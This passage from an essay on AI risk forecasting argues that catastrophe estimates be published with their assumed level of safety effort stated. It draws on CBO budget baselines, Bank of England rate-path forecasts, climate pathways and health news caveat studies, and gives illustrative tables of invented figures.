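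A workshop by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute came closer to evaluating particular policies. About 20 forecasters and specialists in AI and policy took part. Some questions asked for the chance of a development such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly make themselves more capable, with and without a given policy. The aim was to find the most effective new policies. Asking a similar pair of questions about a policy already in force would give an estimate of the effect of repealing it.

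### Is "no effort" a coherent condition?

Researchers seldom ask about a withdrawal of safety effort, perhaps partly because that condition is hard to define. Christiano said of his own estimates that a complete lack of effort to avoid an AI takeover "doesn't seem like a fully coherent counterfactual". He also found it hard to separate government regulation from what companies do voluntarily.

According to Shah, Ord thought estimates were clearer without conditions, because it is usually unclear what a condition means. With an unconditional estimate, everyone knows which world it is about, and people can eventually check the forecast if the event can happen without killing everyone.

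But forecasters still have to think about effort when they leave out the condition. To estimate the risk over the following hundred years, Ord had to form some view of how much people would do about it, and his estimate doesn't tell a reader how doing less would change the risk. The objection is also weaker when the condition specifies which effort is cut. Shah added that Ord liked the condition "without action from longtermists" when they discussed it in person, presumably because it identifies whose work is missing.

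Christiano also clarified his estimate when someone questioned him about it. In his scenario, police and armed forces could still use AI to enforce the law and win wars, but governments would not pass many new laws against AI. A survey can prevent much of this ambiguity by stating which measures end, when they end, what other people may do in response, and what period the estimate covers.

### A question about a specific cut

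The testing office in the question below is imaginary. A researcher could replace it with a real one and describe its actual staff and powers.

> A national AI testing office employs 200 people. Before a company releases a highly capable new model, the office checks whether it could help someone build biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. The office can delay a release for up to 60 days. Suppose a drafting error in the budget closes the office on July 1, 2027, and the legislature does not reopen it or create a substitute before July 1, 2032. Companies, other agencies and foreign governments may respond in any way you think likely, including by testing more or less than before. (a) What is the probability that, between those two dates, an event that would not have happened without AI kills more than one million people? (b) What is it if the office instead stays open for the whole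 period, with the same powers and enough staff to test every such model? (c) What is it if you assume nothing about the office's future?

The answer to (a) is a reduced-effort estimate. The answer to (b) is a current-effort estimate for this one office, while everything else develops as the forecaster expects. The answer to (c) is an all-things-considered estimate. Subtracting (b) from (a) gives the effect of closing the office. The drafting error is included so that the closure gives forecasters no evidence about how dangerous AI is.

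Each detail prevents a misunderstanding. Without the description of the office, one expert might picture a few inspectors and another a regulator that can ban models. The date matters because testing may prevent more harm once AI is more capable, and the biosecurity study showed how quickly a forecaster's understanding of AI can go out of date. The five-year period leaves time for untested models to reach the public and for someone to misuse them. Over only six months, most models in use would be ones the office had already tested, so closing the office would look harmless.

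The sentence about the legislature rules out the assumption that the office will reopen. Without that sentence, an optimist could give a low answer to (a) because they expected lawmakers to restore the office after the first serious accident. The answer would then partly measure the risk with the office open.

Companies' responses need different treatment, because a legislature that closes the office can't control them but will face their consequences. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 2 percent if the office stays open and 2.4 percent if it closes. The forecaster may expect companies to take over most of the testing. A researcher can check by also asking for the risk if companies test no more than they did before the closure. If the answer is 4 percent, the legislature can see that the small effect of closing the office depends on companies doing more testing. It would then be self-undermining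 to cite the 2.4 percent as a reason to let companies stop testing.

This also deals with Christiano's difficulty in separating voluntary measures from regulation. The forecaster doesn't have to decide which of a company's tests count as safety effort, because only the office's work disappears and everything the company does, for whatever reason, counts as part of its response.

### Can experts judge such small differences?

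A skeptic could accept that the question is clear but doubt the answers. In the survey that Parry and colleagues describe, a quarter of the forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005 percent or less and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more. When experts' estimates of the total risk differ by a factor of 200, asking them about a change of 0.4 percentage points may seem absurd.

Asking each expert both versions removes much of that disagreement from the comparison. One expert's estimate may rise from 0.01 to 0.012 percent and another's from 5 to 6 percent. They disagree enormously about the danger, but both think the closure would raise it by a fifth. A government would still need to know the total risk to decide whether that increase is worth worrying about, but it would know that the experts agree on its relative size.

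Experts who answer both versions can guess what the researcher expects. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the average severity of all 24 risks fell under pragmatic mitigations. That should happen if mitigation works, but it would also happen if experts felt obliged to give a lower number to the scenario with more effort. Researchers can check for this by giving some experts only (a) and others only (b), though they would need large groups because experts disagree so widely. They can also tell participants that "no difference" is an acceptable answer, and ask for reasons.

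A survey can cover only so many combinations of cuts. Three possible cuts give eight combinations, including no cuts at all, and ten give 1,024, which is more questions than anyone will answer carefully. It would be more practical to ask about each cut the government is seriously considering, and then about the whole package, since one measure may be a backup for another.

Finally, nobody can score the answer to (a) if the office stays open, and even if it closed, a single five-year period without a catastrophe would reveal little. Researchers can also ask about consequences that would appear sooner, such as how many of the five largest AI companies would hire more testers within a year of the closure, and how likely one of them would be to release a model and then withdraw it because of a dangerous fault. If the office did close, people could check these forecasts within a year or two. An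 expert who had expected companies to take over the testing, and then saw them cut it, would have reason to raise their risk estimate while there was still time to reopen the office.

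## How to publish an estimate with its assumptions attached

A forecaster who has estimated the risk with and without a testing office still has to decide which figures to publish. Ord published a single figure for each danger because he thought assuming business as usual would overstate the chance of catastrophe.

A commenter on MichaelA's online post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) drew a different lesson from Ord's explanation. Because society's choices shape the future, the commenter wrote, people should talk more often about the risk in particular scenarios, such as the path Ord expected, one where society acts more wisely, and one where it makes major mistakes. Each scenario would have its own probability.

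A forecaster may want to publish both figures, since an insurer needs Ord's kind and a legislature needs the commenter's. But when there are more numbers, people have more to leave out or misquote, as budget analysts, central bankers and climate scientists have found.

### The US budget under current law

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress nonpartisan budget analysis, made the opposite choice from Ord. For its main ten-year projection, the baseline, CBO generally assumes that current tax and spending laws stay in place. According to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the office doesn't try to predict how Congress will change the law. When a committee approves a bill, CBO publishes an estimate of how the bill would change spending and revenue relative to the baseline, allowing for how people would react.

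Crippen (2002), then director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), told the Senate in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* that a baseline that included guesses about future laws would be a poor benchmark for measuring the effect of a new one. If CBO had averaged over the chance of a tax cut, for instance, nobody could tell how much of a projected surplus was left to pay for it.

Politicians have still treated the baseline as a forecast. In January 2001, CBO projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion over the following decade. A month later, Bush (2001), in *The President's Radio Address*, called this "the surplus the Federal Government expects to collect" and proposed returning about a quarter of it to taxpayers. Subtracting the cost of a tax cut from the baseline is a proper use of it, but the remaining three quarters of the surplus would exist only if Congress changed nothing else and the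 economy grew as projected.

Within a year the projection had fallen to $1.6 trillion, and new laws accounted for about 60 percent of the drop. Over the decade the government ran a deficit of about $6.2 trillion. CBO (2011) attributed $8.5 trillion of the $11.8 trillion swing to legislation, though it called the breakdown very rough. By its original estimates, the June 2001 tax cut cost about $1.3 trillion before interest, and later increases in annual spending cost $2.9 trillion. Lawmakers could have found each measure affordable by comparing it with the same projected surplus.

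CBO also publishes alternatives to its baseline. *The 2012 Long-Term Budget Outlook* projected that federal debt would fall to 53 percent of GDP by 2037 under a scenario close to current law, in which many tax cuts would expire. If Congress extended most of those tax cuts and set aside planned limits on spending, debt would approach 200 percent. CBO predicted neither outcome, but publishing both made it easy to correct anyone who cited the 53 percent as proof that the country could afford to extend the tax cuts.

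Whoever chooses the baseline can change what a bill appears to cost. In 2025, Congress was considering a large tax and spending bill, and tax cuts from 2017 were due to expire at the end of the year. In *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*, Congressional Budget Office (CBO) director Swagel (2025) reported that one part of the bill would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits through 2034, compared with the office's usual baseline. The same part would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion compared with a baseline adjusted by the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* explains that the second baseline assumed the tax cuts would continue, so extending them seemed to cost nothing.

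An AI estimate could hide a cut in the same way. Suppose a law requiring safety tests expires in 2028. If "current effort" means current law, the estimate already assumes the tests end that year, so letting the law lapse appears to add no risk. If it means current practice, the estimate assumes the tests continue, and the lapse counts as a withdrawal. CBO's baseline departs from strict current law in several ways, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline*. For example, CBO assumes that funding Congress approves one year at a time will continue and keep up with inflation.

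CBO states such choices explicitly. CBO (2026) lists the cut-off dates for its latest baseline, such as January 14, 2026, for laws that affect the budget. It also explains why the projections changed. One law passed in 2025 added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits, while higher tariffs reduced them by $3.0 trillion. AI forecasters who lower an estimate could similarly report how much of the change came from new safety measures and how much from evidence that the hazard was smaller than they had thought.

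### A recession forecast that the Bank of England disowned

The Bank of England's forecasts depend on the interest rates the Bank itself will set. Its forecasters usually take the path of rates that financial markets expect and work out what would happen to the economy if the Bank followed it. The path used in November 2022 peaked at about 5.25 percent, according to *Bank Rate increased to 3%* (2022). On that path, the forecast was for the longest recession on record, with the economy shrinking by 2.9 percent.

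The Bank did not expect to follow this path. On the day it published the forecast, it raised its rate to 3 percent and said the peak would be "lower than priced into financial markets" (Bloomberg News, *BOE Hikes by 75 Basis Points But Rejects Market Rate Path*, 2022). It also published a second forecast, assuming the rate would stay at 3 percent.

Having both forecasts, rather than a single best guess, let a careful reader compare the effects of different interest rates. At the Bank of England's press conference (2022), Chris Giles of the Financial Times pointed out that forecast inflation ended up closer to the Bank's target with the rate at 3 percent than on the market path. He asked whether people could conclude that the Bank thought rates should stay near where they were.

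But the forecast recession made the news, and in Bloomberg News' *UK Economists Say BOE Outlook for Deep Recession is Misleading* (2022), leading economists warned that the Bank could make a bad situation worse by publishing forecasts based on rates it did not intend to set. One of them, Jagjit Chadha, said raising the prospect of a recession could amplify the shock. A forecaster who publishes an alarming estimate of AI catastrophe that assumes reduced safety effort runs a similar risk, because reporters may present it as a prediction of what will happen.

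The assumption also went out of date quickly. The Bank had averaged market expectations over several days in October, and by the evening before publication the expected peak had fallen to about 4.75 percent, according to the Bank of England's opening remarks (2022). Expectations then changed again, and the Bank raised its rate to 5.25 percent in August 2023, but no two-year recession followed. Because the Bank had published the path, people could see that this assumption had roughly come true and the forecast had not, though energy prices and government budgets had also changed by then.

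### Climate pathways without probabilities

Climate scientists project warming separately for several emissions pathways, so governments can compare strong and weak policies without first agreeing on what policies other countries will adopt. This keeps guesses about politics out of estimates of how the climate responds to emissions.

The four climate pathways published around 2010 came without probabilities. Readers who wanted to know where the world was heading had to pick one, and hundreds of papers used RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Without probabilities, someone who wants a reassuring default can also choose a mild scenario, as the EPA did with the baseline for its endangerment repeal.

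Putting a rough probability on each pathway would have made either choice harder to pass off as the expected future. Scientists had a reason not to, since they have no special expertise in what governments will do, and neither do many AI researchers. But a forecaster who publishes an all-things-considered estimate has already made a judgment about that, so publishing that judgment too adds no new speculation.

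### What to put in an AI estimate

People who publish AI estimates can state their baseline, as the budget office does, and compare paths, as the Bank does. They can also include probabilities, which the climate pathways lacked.

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The event, the period it covers and the date of the estimate | People compare estimates of different disasters, or quote an old one as current |
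| The risk with named measures withdrawn, held at today's level and strengthened | People apply an average to a future with a cut |
| The probability of each path | People mistake an extreme path for the expected one |
| The measures that matter most | Legislators cut something important because it looks minor |
| Events that would void the estimate | People go on citing it after its assumptions have failed |
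| A sentence on what the figure cannot support | Readers have to work out the limits for themselves |

Defining the event takes more care than it seems to. MichaelA could not tell which dangers Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for "unaligned AI" covered. It might have covered only AI that pursues its own goals, or it might also have included AI that makes a disastrous mistake while trying to follow instructions, or that faithfully obeys a malicious owner. These dangers call for different protections, so a reader who doesn't know which ones the estimate covers can't tell which cuts to safety effort would matter.

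### "AI extinction risk is 1%", rewritten

The next two tables apply the format to the sentence "AI extinction risk is 1%". All the numbers are invented to show how the parts fit together.

| Part | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Event | AI causes the death of every human being before January 1, 2051 |
| Date of estimate | December 5, 2026 |
| Overall estimate | 1%, averaged over what people may do about the risk |
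| Measures covered | Outside testing of advanced AI models before release, safety research at AI companies, and monitoring of AI agents |
| Meaning of "held" | Each new model gets as much testing, research and monitoring as today's models do, even if a law expires or companies release more models |
| Meaning of "strengthened" | Testers can also block a release, and companies double the share of computing power that they give to safety research |
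| Most important measure | Safety research. The risk is 3.5% if only research ends, 2% if only testing ends and 1.8% if only monitoring ends |
| Events that void the estimate | AI systems design their successors without human researchers, or a major AI company stops allowing outside tests |
| What the figure cannot support | The 1% is not a reason to withdraw these measures or to leave them as they are. The 8% below is not a forecast |

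| Path | Probability | Risk in futures where it happens | Risk if an accident brings it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three measures withdrawn by 2028 | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| Held | 40% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Strengthened | 50% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The third column contains conditional probabilities. Multiplying each by the probability of its path and adding the results gives the headline estimate of 1% (0.10 × 4% + 0.40 × 1% + 0.50 × 0.4%). The last column contains interventional probabilities. Withdrawing all three measures would raise the risk from 1.2% to 8%.

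The two columns differ for the same reason as in the two-worlds example. This forecaster sees a one in five chance that AI is dangerous, and thinks that if it is, ending the safety measures would bring a 40 percent risk of extinction. If an accident ends the measures, the risk is therefore 8 percent. If people choose to end them, the risk is 4 percent, because the forecaster thinks AI is dangerous in only one in ten of the futures where people make that choice. A forecaster who thinks that how the measures end is no evidence of whether AI is dangerous can leave out one column.

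The entry on individual measures shows how much each one compensates for the loss of the others. Ending research alone adds 2.3 percentage points to the 1.2 percent estimate, ending testing alone adds 0.8, and ending monitoring alone adds 0.6. These increases sum to 3.7 points, but ending all three together adds 6.8. A legislature that approved the cuts one at a time, using only the separate figures, would underestimate the added risk by almost half.

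If protection stays as it is today, the estimate is 1.2 percent. The 1 percent figure doesn't describe that case either, because it includes a 50 percent chance that protection will be strengthened.

The forecaster needs to check regularly for the voiding events, because advances in AI can make an estimate out of date before it is published, as happened in the biosecurity study. Readers might still be able to use parts of the second table if one company refused outside tests, but the forecaster would have to redo the whole estimate if AI systems began designing their successors.

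Few people will read two tables, so the forecaster also needs a sentence for reporters to quote, such as "I put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2051 at about 1 percent given the safety work I expect, and about 8 percent if today's main protections end." The second figure makes it harder to cite the first as a reason for ending those protections.

### Do caveats survive in the news?

Health researchers have tested what happens to this kind of wording when journalists report it. For *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues worked with nine British press offices on 312 press releases, then examined the 2,257 resulting news stories. Many of the releases described studies that had found a link, such as one between wine and cancer, but had not shown that one caused the other.

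The researchers randomly assigned the press releases to four groups. For one group, they suggested wording the headline and main claims to fit the evidence, for example by saying that wine "may" increase the risk of cancer. For another, they suggested adding a separate statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant word change. The press offices could reject any suggestion.

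When the researchers had suggested adding a separate statement to a release, 15 percent of the stories based on it included one, compared with 10 percent for the other releases. The difference could have been due to chance. The comparison was weak because press offices rejected many of the suggestions and some of the other releases already had such a statement.

Comparing releases by what they actually contained gave a much larger difference. When a release had a statement about cause and effect, 20 percent of the stories had one too, compared with under 1 percent when it didn't. This comparison isn't randomized, so other differences between the releases may explain part of the gap. Still, reporters are unlikely to add a caveat they have never seen. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found a similar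 pattern in an earlier set of 996 releases.

Including a caveat seems to help, but four out of five stories still left it out. News stories kept the caution more often when it was part of the claim itself. For studies that had only found a link, 56 percent of news headlines were suitably cautious when the release's headline was, compared with 23 percent when it wasn't. This is also only a correlation, but it suggests putting the condition in the same sentence as the estimate, as in the quotable sentence above, instead of in a note at the end.

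Adams and colleagues found no sign that caution reduced news coverage of press releases, which may reassure forecasters who worry that reporters will ignore a complicated estimate. Releases with a statement about cause and effect got into the news more often than those without one (66 versus 52 percent), though this may be because better press offices wrote both the statements and the more newsworthy releases.

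These results may not fully apply to AI. Reporters covering a health study usually have a press release in front of them, but many AI estimates, like Hubinger's, come from brief public remarks. Politicians may quote an estimate years later from someone else's article. Extinction is more dramatic than most health news, so an editor might print only the 8 percent, as happened with the Bank of England's recession.

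The trial measured what journalists published, not what readers remembered. Adams and colleagues cite related research in which readers of stories with caveats rated the scientists as less confident but were just as interested. That is evidence that readers notice caveats, but they could still forget them before they vote or write to a legislator.

Researchers could test this for AI directly by randomly assigning people to read one of three short news stories. One would report only the 1 percent estimate, another would add the condition near the end, and the third would put both the 1 percent and 8 percent figures in the headline. A week later, the researchers would ask everyone what the forecaster thought the risk would be if today's protections ended. Anyone who answered "about 1 percent" would be treating the estimate as if it didn't depend on those protections. The researchers should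 also ask what risk the forecaster actually expected, because a format that left people remembering 8 percent as the forecast would also mislead them.

### When the risk without protection is a guess

On AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers turn back into vague fears. They give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Adding an estimate that assumes reduced safety effort might seem to make this worse, since nobody has seen companies build highly capable AI and then drop their safety work.

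The headline estimate also depends partly on a guess about the risk under reduced effort. In the illustrative forecast, futures in which people withdraw the measures contribute 0.4 percentage points of the 1 percent. If the forecaster has no idea what the risk would be in those futures, the 1 percent is just as doubtful. The estimate still includes that guess when the forecaster leaves out the reduced-effort figure, but readers can't see it.

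However, a forecaster who sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that safety effort will be withdrawn can be quite sure of the headline estimate without knowing much about the risk after a withdrawal, because even certain extinction on that path would add only 0.1 percentage points. Such a forecaster could honestly write "not estimated" for that path. Legislators considering a withdrawal would then know that they can't use the forecast to judge its risk, which they couldn't learn from the 1 percent figure alone.

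Most forecasters could give a range instead of a single number. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and the reduced-effort figure is probably less certain than that. A range of 2 to 25 percent, given in place of 8 percent, is too wide for a precise comparison of costs and benefits, but it still excludes the 1 percent that a careless reader would have used.

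Two figures from the same person may also be harder to misread than one. Khan and a worried activist can disagree about whether 15 percent is high, but if the same forecaster puts the risk at 40 percent after a cut in safety effort, both can see that the forecaster expects the cut to more than double the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor would let forecasters keep publishing, but want each forecast to come with a clear explanation of the process and evidence behind it, so that policymakers can judge whether it is good enough to act on. The format needs such an explanation too, especially for the withdrawn path. Other people can examine a claim like "The risk rises to 8 percent because company research finds most of the dangerous faults." For instance, they could check how many of those faults outside testers found first, and revise the 8 percent if it was most of them.

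### Could forecasters become advocates?

Someone who publishes 8 percent next to 1 percent may appear to be campaigning for safety budgets. CBO faces the same suspicion whenever it estimates the cost of a popular bill. It makes no policy recommendations, but it regularly publishes the effects of policies Congress is discussing, and every two years it estimates the effects of many ways to reduce the deficit. Some would cut spending and others would raise taxes, so neither party likes all of them.

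People who want to keep the measures can cite the illustrative forecast's estimate that withdrawing them would add 6.8 points to the risk. Opponents of new regulation can cite its estimate that strengthening them would lower the risk by only 0.9 points, and argue that this isn't worth the cost. The forecaster takes no position on what the measures cost or how much risk a society should accept.

A forecaster can still influence the debate by choosing which questions to ask. Estimating the effects of only those cuts that one party proposes, or defining "held" so that it hides a planned cut, would favor one side. CBO has less freedom to do this because a 1985 law sets many of the rules for its baseline. AI forecasters could agree on definitions before anyone proposes a particular cut, and estimate the effects of both the measures they value and those they consider useless.

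Fixed rules won't stop politicians from preferring another baseline, as the Senate chairman did in 2025. CBO responded by publishing results for both baselines, so readers could see that the difference came from an assumption about the old tax cuts. If a government asked for an AI estimate that treated the end of testing as already settled, a forecaster could also publish one that assumed testing would continue. Comparing the two would show how much risk the government's assumption had hidden, and legislators could still decide that testing was not worth its cost.
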